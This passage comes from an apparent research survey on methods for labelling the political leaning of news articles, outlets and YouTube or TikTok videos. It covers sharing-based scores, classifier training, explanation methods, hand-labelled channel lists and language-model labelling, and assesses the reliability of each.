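| up to 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 68% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 76% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 83% |
| 2 to 3 | 89% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, and the scale runs from −1.86 to 1.88. The scores therefore work well for distinguishing clearly left-wing videos from clearly right-wing ones, but are nearly useless for ranking two similar videos. The text model's scores did about as well on a set of pairs that included 453 videos from outside the matrix.

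In a harder test, at least three people placed each of 937 videos in one of seven bins, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers excluded videos unrelated to US politics and disputed videos, which at least a quarter of the coders called liberal and at least a quarter called conservative. For the remaining 535, the average placement correlated at 0.66 with the text model's scores. With the disputed videos included, the correlation fell to 0.61.

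Some of the gap between 0.66 and 0.891 is due to inconsistent coding. The coders' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.519, and all three chose the same side, or all chose the middle, for just 41 percent of the videos with exactly three coders. When the same person placed videos twice, the two sets of placements correlated at only about 0.84. This inconsistency would lower the scores' correlation with the coders' placements even if the scores were perfect.

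Lai and colleagues also examined the 30 videos on which the coders and the scores differed most, and concluded that the scores were usually more reasonable. Coders had called six far-left videos conservative, often because the videos attacked mainstream Democrats such as Joe Biden. The scores placed these videos on the left because left-wing subreddits shared them. But the 30 also included four parodies and three clips of footage without commentary, for which popularity is a poor guide to content. The reviewers had developed the method themselves, so this evidence is weaker than blind comparisons would be.

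### Scores from Twitter users

A related method averages the estimated political leanings of the people who share a video. *Whose Advantage?* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to YouTube videos about abortion, gun control and Black Lives Matter, using the first fifth of the Twitter users who posted each video.

To estimate these users' politics, the researchers first labeled those with partisan hashtags in their profiles, such as #maga or #voteblue. An algorithm then extended the labels to other users who had many of the same followers. Each user received a score from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and the video's score was the average of its early sharers' scores.

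Precision and recall were above 95 percent on users whose labels the researchers had hidden from the algorithm. However, all of these users advertised their politics in their profiles, so they were probably the easiest to classify.

To convert an average into left, center or right, Lee and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best matched existing hand labels for YouTube channels. For gun control, center ran from 0.478 to 0.716, so a video whose sharers were mostly conservative could still count as center. The researchers used these cut-offs for only 115 of the 268 gun-control videos. They gave the other 153 the hand labels their channels already had.

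As a check, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 gun-control videos, five from each tenth of the score range. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement among several raters, corrected for chance) of 0.69. By majority vote, they labelled 16 videos left-leaning, 24 right-leaning and 10 unknown.

The scores separated left-leaning from right-leaning videos almost perfectly. All 14 labelled videos in the lowest three tenths were left-leaning, and all 23 in the highest six tenths were right-leaning. The remaining tenth contained both. This is encouraging, though the sample is small, covers one polarised topic and relies on the researchers' own judgments.

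Most of the ten unknown videos were footage of shootings and, according to Lee and colleagues, took no stance. They still received scores, and the scores for clips of the 2017 Las Vegas shooting fell in several different parts of the range. Lee and colleagues count it as a success that such scores fit the leaning of the channels. That is reasonable for a study of how each side spreads videos, but a classifier trained on these labels would learn to label some raw footage of a shooting as right-wing.

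### When sharing isn't approval

People also share things to mock them. Suppose the left-wing subreddit had upvoted the think tank's video because its members found it ridiculous, while the right-wing one ignored it. The video's row in the matrix would be 4, 2, 0, the same as the row for the activist's speech, so the two videos would get identical scores. Downvotes would not correct this, because members vote on the post and may upvote one that mocks the video.

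The best evidence on how often users share posts from the other political side comes from *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter* (Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues, 2022). The study tracked about 1.4 million randomly chosen users for four years, along with the accounts of politicians, pundits and news organisations. About 93 percent of the posts that liberal and conservative users shared from these accounts came from their own side. Users added a comment to roughly a third of the posts they shared from the other side, and 63 percent of those comments were negative.

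Multiplying these figures implies that fewer than 2 percent of all shares are posts from the other side with a hostile comment. Mockery should therefore have little effect on the score of an outlet that thousands of people share. It could still badly distort the score of a single item, such as a clip of a politician's blunder that circulates mostly among opponents.

The same study found that about 90 percent of the political accounts people followed were on their own side. This is weaker evidence of homophily than it seems, because Wojcieszak and colleagues estimated users' politics from the accounts they followed. They could estimate this for only 13 percent of the sample, and 60 percent followed none of the political accounts. Labels based on sharing mostly reflect the tastes of a politically engaged minority.

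Eady, Bonneau and colleagues (2024), in *News Sharing on Social Media*, tried to filter out hostile sharing by ignoring links inside quoted tweets, since people often quote a tweet to criticise or ridicule it. This removed 26 percent of ordinary users' links, presumably including many that were shared approvingly.

In *Modeling Political Orientation of Social Media Posts*, Kamal, Little and colleagues (2023) give each post the leaning of the outlet it links to, then switch left and right if the post's wording is negative. This rule treats anger at the news as anger at the outlet. If a tenant linked to a left-leaning paper's report on rising rents and called the increases a disgrace, the post would be labelled right-leaning.

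### Coverage, change and access to data

Labels can be inferred from behavior only for items that enough people share. Lai and colleagues required a video to appear in three subreddits, and Lee and colleagues required at least 100 tweets. A small newspaper's video about a council vote would rarely qualify. A text model like the one Lai and colleagues built can still score it, but that label is a prediction based on more popular videos.

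An outlet's score can also change because new people start sharing it, even if its coverage stays the same. Lai and colleagues warn that their list of subreddits suits US politics in the late 2010s and may need replacing for other periods or places.

Audiences for the same outlet can differ between countries, too. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) calculates separate scores for eight countries but compares only the American scores with earlier ratings. *Results of a Political Cartography of News Sharing* (2026) argues that describing politics in most countries takes more than one dimension, which a single score cannot provide.

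Defenders of these methods can argue that they handle change better than hand labels do. In Lai and colleagues' method, people only have to choose the subreddits. With new Reddit data, the researchers can quickly recalculate the matrix scores and retrain the text model without hiring coders, whereas a hand-labelled list of channels needs new labelling for every update. The researchers also score each video separately, which reveals a wide range of scores within channels such as ABC News and C-SPAN.

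The scores are also stable. When Lai and colleagues randomly dropped a fifth of the subreddits, the new scores correlated at about 0.99 with the old ones. This rules out dependence on a few communities, but it can't test the homophily assumption, because scores based on the remaining subreddits depend on it just as much.

Stronger support comes from politicians, whose views researchers can measure in other ways. Eady and colleagues estimated the ideology of members of Congress from the news sites they linked to. The estimates correlated at 0.96 with scores based on the members' votes. Much of that correlation reflects the gap between the parties. Within each party in each chamber, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.76.

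The links politicians share may in some cases be a better guide to their political leaning than their votes. Voting scores place Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three allies near the middle of the Democratic Party, but the links they share place them to the left of 99 percent of Congress.

Labels inferred from sharing and following can be updated cheaply only while platforms supply the data. Yang and colleagues write that Twitter data have become so hard to obtain that repeating their work would be difficult, and their scores stop in April 2022. Twitter-based labels have therefore largely lost this advantage over human coding.

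### Labels from an author's party

Speeches by politicians can be labeled with the speaker's party, without asking readers to judge them or making assumptions about audiences. They are also one of the few large sources of labels outside the United States. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) presents a collection of speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments, and Touché's *Multilingual Ideology and Power Identification in Parliamentary Debates* (2025) describes a competition to identify the speaker's orientation from such speeches.

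*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) tested a model trained to predict a measure of each Congress member's ideology from two-word phrases in their speeches. On speeches held back from training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.849 with that measure. But the patterns it learned did not carry over to television news, where people use different words to talk about politics.

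Even within Congress, a classifier can perform worse on data from a different period. *Read My Lips* (2018) classified US senators by party with 70 to 95 percent accuracy, depending on the method, but performance declined on sessions four or more years away from the training data.

A classifier of political leaning may learn something other than ideology. *Automating Political Bias Prediction* (2016) cites research in which a classifier trained on parliamentary speeches relied on the language of attack, used by opposition parties, and of defense, used by governing parties. Such a classifier could confuse left with right after a change of government. The Touché competition treats ideology and membership of the governing coalition as separate tasks, which makes them easier to study separately.

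Labeling every speech with its speaker's party also has the same problem as distant supervision, since many speeches contain no partisan argument. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) found that a classifier did poorly on single speeches. It improved after the researchers removed speeches under 30 tokens (words or parts of words), which were mostly procedural formulas, and did well once they combined its predictions for each speaker. They suspect that one speech often doesn't contain enough information to identify a party.

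## How text classifiers are trained on articles and outlets

Developers train classifiers in much the same way wherever the labels come from. They clean the articles, remove those unrelated to politics, turn the rest into numbers, and adjust the classifier's weights until its predictions stop improving. Their choices during these steps affect which clues the classifier uses.

### Cleaning the articles

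A saved news page contains the article along with bylines, slogans and the outlet's name. Most labels are assigned to outlets, so a classifier could score well using these details alone. Baly and colleagues therefore deleted the names of authors and outlets.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, cleaned 3.7 million US political articles from eleven outlets. They discarded photo galleries, weekly digests and near-duplicates, and masked every phrase in which an outlet mentioned itself. They also removed any of an article's first two or last two paragraphs that contained a sentence the outlet had printed more than a hundred times, such as a standing note about a columnist's other jobs.

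These steps do not remove an outlet's house style. In two reports that Liu and colleagues print side by side, the Washington Times writes "Mr. Trump" where Breitbart writes "Trump", and filtering out a list of outlet names would not remove that difference.

### Removing non-political text

If a left-rated newspaper's recipes stay in the training set, the classifier learns that words about cooking indicate a left leaning. Liu and colleagues built a filter to separate political pages from non-political ones. They treated pages with "/politics/" or "/election/" in the web address as political and pages with "/sports/" or "/fashion/" as non-political, and trained a classifier on the two groups. They then added the other pages it classified most confidently and retrained it on about 1.9 million pages. The final filter correctly classified about 88 percent of the 888 pages they had labelled by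 hand.

Volf and Simko compared three ready-made filters for separating political from non-political texts. They tested them on a pooled sample of up to 1,000 texts from each of their collections, about half of them political. The best filter, a language model called Political DEBATE, was 90.4 percent accurate, compared with 76.3 and 69.5 percent for the others. It wrongly rejected political texts more often than it let non-political ones through.

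On one large collection of news articles, however, the same filter scored only 33 percent, mostly because many of the ground-truth labels were wrong. Volf and Simko had marked every article as political because each came with a label of left, center or right, but most of the two thirds that the filter rejected were not political. The pooled sample included texts from this collection, so the filter's score of 90.4 percent on that sample probably understates its accuracy slightly.

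Most articles in the unfiltered collection were not about politics, so a classifier trained on it would have learned mostly from political labels attached to non-political articles. Volf and Simko removed the articles that the filter rejected with a confidence above 0.99. This cut-off is less cautious than it looks because the filter's confidence exceeds 0.99 in 90 percent of cases.

### Adjusting the weights

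The report on the rent cap, reduced to three uses of "working families" and one of "property rights", received probabilities of 0.72 for left, 0.24 for center and 0.04 for right. If its ground-truth label is center, the penalty, or loss, is 1.43. The training procedure changes each weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (probability − target) × count

The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other two. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change as follows:

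| Class | "working families", before and after | "property rights", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 → 0.58 | −0.50 → −0.57 |
| Center | 0.20 → 0.43 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Right | −0.60 → −0.61 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

With the new weights, the probability of center and the loss are both 0.57. "Working families" now counts more towards center, whether or not the phrase had anything to do with the label.

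BERT, the language model that Baly and colleagues used, has 110 million weights. Training adjusts them in very small steps to lower the loss, using several articles at a time. Baly and colleagues got their best results with a learning rate, which scales the size of each step, of 0.00002. Volf and Simko found that a model that started training at the full rate sometimes ended up giving every text the same label. They solved this by raising the rate gradually over the first 15 percent of the steps.

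### Rare classes and when to stop

A classifier can have a low total loss even if it performs poorly on a rare class. One remedy is to give errors on rare classes more weight in the loss. In a training set with 120 center articles and 30 right-leaning ones, each right-leaning article could count four times as much as a center one. Volf and Simko report that weighting did not solve the problem for them. They had too few center texts, so they had to draw extra ones from the collections that contained them until the classes were almost equal.

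Other researchers discard articles or label more. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) describes a classifier whose developers dropped articles from the larger class until they had 7,226 each of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled articles and found it inadequate. They used it to pick out another 450 for an annotator to label, then trained a new version on all 1,450. Equal classes make training easier, but the classifier also learns base rates that real news may not have.

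Training a classifier for too long makes it worse, because it begins to memorise its examples. In one of Volf and Simko's runs, F1 on the validation set peaked after about 7,000 steps, and the validation loss then rose steeply. Baly and colleagues used F1 to choose which version of their classifier to keep, as did Liu and colleagues.

### Three generations of classifier

Suppose the rent report contains one of these two sentences:

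- Tenants, not landlords, will pay for the cap.
- Landlords, not tenants, will pay for the cap.

The first is an argument against the cap and the second an argument for it.

**Word and phrase counts.** The sentences contain the same eight words, so a classifier that counts single words must treat them identically. A classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words can distinguish them, because only one contains "landlords will". But the pair helps only if it occurred often enough in training for the classifier to learn a sensible weight. Developers commonly multiply each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words, a method called TF-IDF, so that "the" contributes almost nothing. Counting words and phrases takes little computation and works on articles of any length, and anyone can look up the weight of a phrase.

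**Fine-tuned transformers.** BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network. It splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and parts of words. Before it receives any political labels, its developers train it to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides (*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, 2026). The vector for each token depends on its neighbours, so "landlords" gets a different vector in each sentence about the cap, and the classifier can in principle use the difference in who pays. It can also use a synonym that never appeared in the labelled articles. For the same paper, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to predict the party of the politician who shared an article. The paper reports that RoBERTa did significantly better than earlier methods on a separate set of human-labelled articles.

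Transformers usually receive only the beginning of a long article. Baly and colleagues cut off the text after 512 tokens, and Volf and Simko after 256, which covers less than half of the 600-word rent report. Volf and Simko found no measurable loss from the shorter limit and suggest that the political leaning of most texts is clear from the start. The classifier would still not receive a landlord's reply in the report's last paragraph.

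**Further training on political news.** Liu and colleagues took RoBERTa and gave it more training on their news collection before fine-tuning it. They call the resulting model POLITICS. An algorithm first grouped articles from different outlets that covered the same story within a few days of each other. The training then compared three articles at a time. For the rent cap, these could be a report from a left-rated outlet (A), one from another left-rated outlet (B) and one from a right-rated outlet (C):

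loss = max(0, distance between A and B − distance between A and C + 0.5)

If the vectors for A and B are 0.9 apart and those for A and C are 0.6 apart, the loss is 0.8. The loss is zero only when C is at least 0.5 farther from A than B is. All three articles describe the same vote, so the model can't separate them by topic.

The model could still separate the articles by outlet, so Liu and colleagues added another comparison to discourage this. The added comparison keeps A and B but replaces C with an article from A's outlet about a different story. To lower the loss, the model has to place two outlets' reports on the rent cap closer together than two unrelated articles from one newspaper. The labels in these comparisons are still assigned by outlet, based on AllSides and Ad Fontes Media.

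The macro-F1 scores for three of Liu and colleagues' tests show that newer models do not always win:

| Test material | Training items | Word and phrase counts | BERT | RoBERTa | POLITICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles from AllSides | 7,878 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Articles from SemEval-2019 | 425 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Speeches in the US Congress | 7,000 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

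Counting words and phrases worked better than BERT on two of the three tests. The further training helped most where labelled examples were scarce and made almost no difference on the AllSides articles. Those articles were split by date rather than by outlet, so recognising the outlet could have helped every model on that test.

Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out each comparison in turn. Without the same-story comparison, the score on the SemEval articles fell by 16 points. Without the one that discourages recognising outlets, the average over six tests of political leaning rose by 0.2 points. They regard that comparison as a guard against shortcuts, and such a guard may well lower scores slightly on tests where shortcuts work.

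Volf and Simko obtained similar results when they fine-tuned four models on up to 2,000 texts from one collection at a time. POLITICS averaged an F1 of 0.81 on the seven collections with a center class, while the other three models averaged between 0.71 and 0.75. One of the seven consists of articles used in POLITICS' further training, which gave it an advantage there. Scores can be much lower on articles that people have labelled individually. Ceron and colleagues report scores of 0.50 and 0.59 on their set of such articles for two sizes of ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT.

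### Classifying a whole outlet

A developer can label an outlet by classifying its articles and adding up the results, or by training a classifier that takes the whole outlet as input.

D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022), in *Machine-learning media bias*, used no political labels. They took about a million articles from about a hundred newspapers and used the frequencies of phrases to predict which newspaper had published each one. By analysing these predictions, they placed the newspapers on a map with two dimensions, which they interpret as left–right and as bias for or against the establishment. The map agrees well with human ratings. This approach deliberately uses each newspaper's characteristic language, which Baly and colleagues tried to suppress. That is reasonable for describing newspapers, but people must still decide what the dimensions mean.

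Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, used metadata from GDELT instead of the articles' text. GDELT is a database that monitors news worldwide and tags each article with themes and measures of tone. Using English-language articles from 2022, they calculated the share of each website's articles on every theme, the average length and tone of those articles, and how often they came with images or video. According to *Groundbreaking AI model uncovers hidden patterns of political bias in online news* (Dolan, 2025), there were more than 500 themes and nearly 7,000 figures per site.

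The researchers trained classifiers to reproduce Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings in five categories and, separately, labels based on which websites registered Republicans and Democrats shared on Twitter. The table gives the accuracy of the best of four types of model in each case:

| Information about each website | MBFC ratings | Sharing labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest category) | 45.4% | 40.8% |
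| Tone and wording | 68.9% | 55.6% |
| Number and length of articles, images | 63.0% | 59.2% |
| All of these | 72.3% | 57.9% |
| All of these, plus MBFC's other ratings | 76.5% | not tested |

The model that scored 76 percent received MBFC's own ratings of each site's credibility and factual accuracy, among other things, although Dolan's press report gives the score as the result for tone and coverage together. A site with those ratings normally has an MBFC leaning label too, so predicting its leaning adds little. For sites that MBFC has not reviewed, the relevant figure is 72.3 percent.

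Rönnback and colleagues also compared the labels with each other. MBFC's labels matched the sharing labels on 46 percent of the websites that had both, and matched AllSides' labels on 57 percent of 293 websites. A classifier that matches MBFC 72 percent of the time has therefore probably learned some patterns specific to MBFC's ratings, as well as patterns the raters share.

Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, used what a large language model had learned about outlets during training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each outlet's web address and asked for the outlet's leaning on 16 policy areas, including abortion, taxes and gun rights. The policy areas and the definitions of left and right came from MBFC's method. GPT-3.5 returned a leaning and a reason for each area, and the researchers fine-tuned BERT on these answers to predict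 MBFC's label for the outlet.

Accuracy was 93.5 percent with three categories, compared with 42.7 percent for always choosing the most common one. With five categories and a different set of questions, the best accuracy was 70 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the same baseline. The 70 percent is slightly below the 72.3 percent from GDELT data, but it is a larger improvement over always choosing the most common category.

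Much of this success comes from the outlets' reputations. Meta's LLaMA3-70B sorted outlets into three categories with 87.4 percent accuracy from their names alone. Its accuracy was only 75 percent when Mujahid and colleagues also gave it summaries of five articles, though they tested this on a smaller set of outlets. MBFC publishes its reviews online, so a language model may also have been trained on the ratings it is supposed to predict. Accuracy was lower for less popular outlets and for those outside the United States. Automatic labels would be most useful for these outlets, because readers are less likely to know their politics.

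### Names, house style and loaded words

You can inspect the weights of a phrase-count classifier directly, but a neural network has too many weights, and they interact in too complex a way, to interpret like this. A method called LIME helps explain a neural network's predictions by removing words from an article and recording how the predicted probabilities change.

*Balancing Transparency and Accuracy* (Nunez Martinez, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2024) used LIME to identify the words that most influenced a neural network trained on articles from eight US outlets. The network had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 on other articles from the same outlets. Some of the most influential words were parts of outlets' names, such as "Palmer" and "Report" for the left-wing Palmer Report and "AP" for the Associated Press. Others, such as "said" and "apparently", had no political meaning but were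 common in certain outlets. Only the remaining words, such as "Trump", "GOP" and "leftist", had an obvious connection to politics.

For comparison, the researchers built a model whose reasoning is easy to follow. It finds the verbs and adjectives that describe each noun and scores how positive or negative they are. It then gives each article the label of the class whose average scores are most similar to the article's. In their example, left-wing articles average −0.7 towards Trump and 0.3 towards immigrants, and right-wing articles average 0.8 towards Trump. A new article that scores −0.3 towards Trump and 0.1 towards immigrants is closest to the left-wing averages, so the model labels it left-wing.

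This model's F1 scores were only 0.51 to 0.57. It sometimes attaches a description to the wrong noun, and it counts attitudes towards nouns that have nothing to do with politics, but these mistakes are easy to trace. The network's higher scores depend a good deal on outlet names and house style, which don't help it classify articles from an unfamiliar outlet.

### Topic as evidence and as a confound

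Rönnback and colleagues used a related method, SHAP, which estimates how much each figure about a website contributed to its label. The classifier labeled Breitbart as right partly because of how much the site wrote about cartels, kidnapping and other crime. An editor's choice to give these subjects a lot of space can reflect the outlet's politics.

The same kind of evidence led the classifier to label The Conservative Treehouse, a right-wing site, as left-leaning, largely because the site had published many articles on hate crime. The number of articles on a subject doesn't show which side they take. Location can also mislead, as when a newspaper near the Mexican border covers cartels because they operate nearby. SHAP showed that the classifier did use geographical coordinates. Sanitation and exhumation were also among the influential themes, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

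Topic is weaker evidence of political leaning for a single article than for an outlet. If right-rated outlets write more about immigration, a classifier can learn to label any article on immigration as right-leaning, including one that argues for admitting more people. Baly and colleagues chose AllSides' balanced roundups partly to prevent this, since a classifier trained on them can't use the choice of story as a clue.

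Balancing the topics does not remove differences in which facts articles report. When Donald Trump tested positive for COVID-19 in 2020, Daily Kos accused him of lying about when he got the result. The Washington Times and Breitbart quoted him thanking supporters and saying that he was doing well. Liu and colleagues use these reports to show that an article can lean to one side through the events it selects, even when its wording is neutral. The passages they quote from the two right-rated outlets do not attack the other side and contain almost no loaded words, so a classifier that looks only for partisan language would find little in them.

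## How videos are classified

Most programs that classify videos use only text, which may be what the uploader wrote about the video (its title, description and tags) or a transcript of what people say in it. The method is then the same as for articles.

The label can depend on which text the classifier receives. Suppose a channel posts a video called "Council votes on rent cap", with a description that links to a tenants' union. Most of the transcript is a speech by a landlord. The host plays the speech to ridicule it, but mainly through tone of voice, which the transcript doesn't capture. A classifier could label the video center from its title, left from its description and right from its transcript.

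### Hand-labelled channels

Rating organisations cover the large broadcasters on YouTube but few independent commentators, so researchers have labelled channels themselves. Later work builds on two channel lists from 2019.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined whether viewers move towards far-right content. It sorted 281 channels into three communities. Alt-right channels support white supremacist ideas such as a white ethnostate. Alt-lite channels deny being white supremacist but often entertain related ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ.

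Two of the researchers labelled most of these channels. For each channel, they looked at the most popular videos, watched at least five minutes in total, and could search the web for the creator's name. They agreed on about 76 percent of the channels and settled the rest by discussion. They also added 68 media channels from Media Bias/Fact Check's lists. The scheme has no category for independent commentators on the left.

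*Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019) covered 816 channels, nearly all with more than 10,000 subscribers and all with at least 30 percent of their content on US politics or culture. Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer classified each channel as left, center or right and assigned it up to four of 18 finer tags, such as Socialist, Libertarian or Conspiracy. A tag needed two votes out of three. Where a channel didn't declare its politics, they looked at how it treated divisive events such as Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. They called the channel left or right if most of its positions were on that side, and usually center if its positions were mixed.

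In their guidelines, Ledwich and Zaitsev told labellers to judge a channel by its own content and ignore outside opinions, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues encouraged web searches. For mainstream outlets, however, Ledwich and Zaitsev did consult Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. Their labellers each watched over 60 hours of video on average, or little more than four minutes for each of the 816 channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev concede that the result is partly subjective. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) reports that the labellers agreed 74 percent of the time on the tag "Anti-SJW" ("SJW" stands for "social justice warrior"), which marks channels that often criticise social justice activism.

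*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* merged the two lists into six classes covering 974 channels. Socialist channels became far left, for example, and Alt-right channels became far right. The "anti-woke" class consists mostly of Intellectual Dark Web and Anti-SJW channels, and a few men's rights channels. The researchers found it easier to define this class by what it opposes, mainly progressive social justice movements and left-leaning institutions, than by any ideology it supports. They placed it between center and right, although many of its creators describe themselves as liberal or non-ideological. They noted that their main findings do not depend on the order of the classes.

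The researchers also had to merge lists with conflicting labels. Ribeiro and colleagues put the channel PragerU in the Intellectual Dark Web, while Ledwich and Zaitsev cite it as an example of a religious conservative channel. PragerU's class in the merged data therefore depends on which list the researchers followed. Joe Rogan's podcast counts as anti-woke under either list, but he interviews people with a wide range of political beliefs. Because every video takes its channel's label, an interview with a socialist would become an anti-woke training example.

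### A classifier for titles

AlDahoul and colleagues trained their title classifier on videos labelled this way. The videos date from 2016 to 2019, and about 10.2 million titles remained after the researchers removed duplicates and missing values. If all of these titles come from the 974 channels, the average channel supplied more than 10,000. The researchers split the data by title, so titles from one channel could appear in the training, validation and test sets.

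They then fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, giving errors on rare classes more weight in the loss. On the test titles, accuracy was 75 percent and weighted F1 was 77 percent. Classifiers built on two older word representations, Word2Vec and GloVe, were 71 and 70 percent accurate. AlDahoul and colleagues calculate that each extra percentage point of accuracy means about 20,000 more correct predictions, so BERT would classify about 80,000 more videos correctly than Word2Vec. However, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the channel's label, and nobody checked how many of those videos lean that way themselves.

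The test does show that a video's title reveals a good deal about the kind of channel that published it. But anyone can look up the label of a channel on the list, so a classifier is useful only for other channels, and the test does not measure its accuracy on those. Titles can include the name of a program or host, and the cleaning described in the paper would leave these clues in place. Testing the classifier on channels excluded from its training data would show how much of the 75 percent accuracy depends on them. The data also end in 2019, so they do not cover how channels title videos about later controversies.

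The paper first appeared as a preprint. The journal version, *PoLYTC* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), names the classifier PoLYTC but uses the same data, divided the same way, and reports the same scores. The preprint presented the classifier as the first for the political leaning of YouTube videos, while the journal version acknowledges an earlier one with three classes. The journal version also claims to outperform the state of the art, but it compares the classifier only with the Word2Vec and GloVe classifiers. It omits the preprint's paragraph on limitations, which noted that some videos on 15 news channels received a different label from their channel, but keeps a shorter warning that channel labels may be wrong for single videos.

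A title is the easiest input to collect and process, but it isn't always available. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* looked up the videos that its panel of Americans had watched, and YouTube returned no data for 20 percent of those videos. Some uploaders had deleted their videos or made them private, and YouTube had closed some channels for breaking its rules. The paper estimated the missing labels from viewers' behavior, such as which news sites they visited just before and after the video. For each class, its classifier ranked a random video from that class above a random video from outside it at least 95 percent of the time. The classifier was trained to predict channel labels, though, so this result is not evidence about the content of the missing videos.

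### Descriptions, tags and sound

Descriptions and tags are almost as easy to use as titles and may contain links, names and keywords that don't fit in a title. YouTube doesn't require them, so some videos have none.

The earlier three-class classifier used them along with sound. In *Predicting the Leading Political Ideology of YouTube Channels*, Dinkov, Ali and colleagues (2019) collected 3,345 videos from 421 news channels and took the channels' labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. They left out outlets rated center-left or center-right, which presumably made the task easier. They took up to five 15-second stretches of speech from each video and computed two sets of measures from the sound. One set came from research on recognising emotion in speech, and the other, called i-vectors, summarises a recording's general characteristics.

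The classifier calculated probabilities for each video, then averaged them to label the whole channel. No channel appeared in both the training and test data.

| Information about the videos | Share of channels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always center) | 42.0% |
| Views, likes, comments and length | 50.4% |
| Sound: i-vectors | 50.9% |
| Sound: emotion measures | 56.6% |
| Captions | 64.6% |
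| Title, description and tags | 68.9% |
| Text and viewing figures | 70.1% |
| Text, viewing figures and both kinds of sound | 72.0% |
| Text, viewing figures and emotion measures | 73.4% |

According to the abstract, sound improves accuracy by more than 6 points over text and viewing figures. In the detailed results, the gain is 3.3 points, from 70.1 to 73.4 percent, or about 14 channels. Some of that gain may be luck, because 73.4 percent is the best result from several combinations the researchers tried. The sound measures might also distinguish studio broadcasts from home recordings, which would help label channels but reveal nothing about a speaker's politics.

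Captions did worse than titles, descriptions and tags, possibly because the researchers had BERT reduce each text to a single list of 768 numbers, which may lose more of a long transcript than of a short description. The 73.4 percent can't be compared with the title classifier's 75 percent, because Dinkov and colleagues sorted whole channels that were new to their classifier into three classes, while AlDahoul and colleagues sorted single titles into six.

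*What Was Written vs. Who Read It* (2020), which profiles news outlets, also uses sound as one of several sources. The researchers averaged the sound and text measures over about 25 videos per channel, so the result again describes an outlet rather than a single video.

### Transcripts

A transcript contains the arguments that a title leaves out. AlDahoul and colleagues recommend transcripts for future work because two videos with similar titles may lean in different directions. But transcripts are longer and take more computing to process, and many videos don't have one. For *In Times of Crisis* (2026), Sosnovik, Violot and Humbert collected French YouTube videos from before and during the 2024 elections. They obtained transcripts for 67 percent of the 150,843 videos from national news channels and 52 percent of those from regional ones. The remaining videos either had no speech or came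 from channels that had switched off automatic captions and supplied none of their own. A study based on transcripts therefore leaves out videos without speech, and may leave out most of a channel's output.

A small language model can label transcripts about as consistently as people do. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Partisan alignment appendix for "Toxic politics and TikTok engagement"*, used Mistral-7B, an open model that researchers can run on their own machines. They gave it the transcript and written caption of each post and asked for a reason followed by one of three labels: Democrat, Republican or Neither. The model's labels matched the human ones 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

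kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be about 0.33 and kappa would be (0.82 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.73. The reported kappa is 0.74, compared with 0.77 between the two human annotators.

The annotators labelled 1,000 samples over four rounds, and Biswas and colleagues used the annotators' disagreements to revise both the guidelines and the prompt. They describe no separate test set, so the prompt may work better on these samples than on new ones. They measured support for a party, which can differ from a position on the left–right scale. Their prompt counts criticism of Democratic politicians as Republican, so a video of a socialist attacking a Democratic mayor for weakening the rent cap would meet that criterion.

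Labels for single videos can also be used to check how well an account's label fits its content. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, chose 67 accounts that had publicly taken a side on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump or Israel and Palestine. Three language models voted on the topic and stance of each video. Of 940 videos on these topics, 754 had a clear stance, and 93.1 percent of those matched the account's side. This is good evidence that openly partisan accounts rarely post videos that oppose their own side. However, about a fifth of such an account's videos on its main topic may take no clear side, and distant supervision would label those as partisan too. Videos from general news channels would probably match their channel's label less often.

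Ibrahim and Girmay still used the account's side as the label in their main analysis, to protect the results from classifier errors. They had expected more errors in languages other than English, but agreement was as high for Arabic videos (93.4 percent) as for English ones (92.6 percent).

### Pictures and multimodal models

Multimodal models accept pictures and sound as well as text. In principle they could detect a flag behind a speaker or a sarcastic tone, but giving a model more of the video doesn't reliably improve its labels.

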